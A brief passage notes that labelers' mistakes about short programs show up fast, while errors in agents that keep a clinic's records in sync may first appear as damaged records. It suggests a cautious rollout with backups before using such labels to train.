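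Expert audits and tests may show within days that labelers misjudged a short program. For agents that keep a clinic's records in sync for months, the first reliable sign of a misjudgment may be a damaged record. The developer can limit the harm by starting with one clinic, keeping backups and waiting for the results before using those labels to train the next model.
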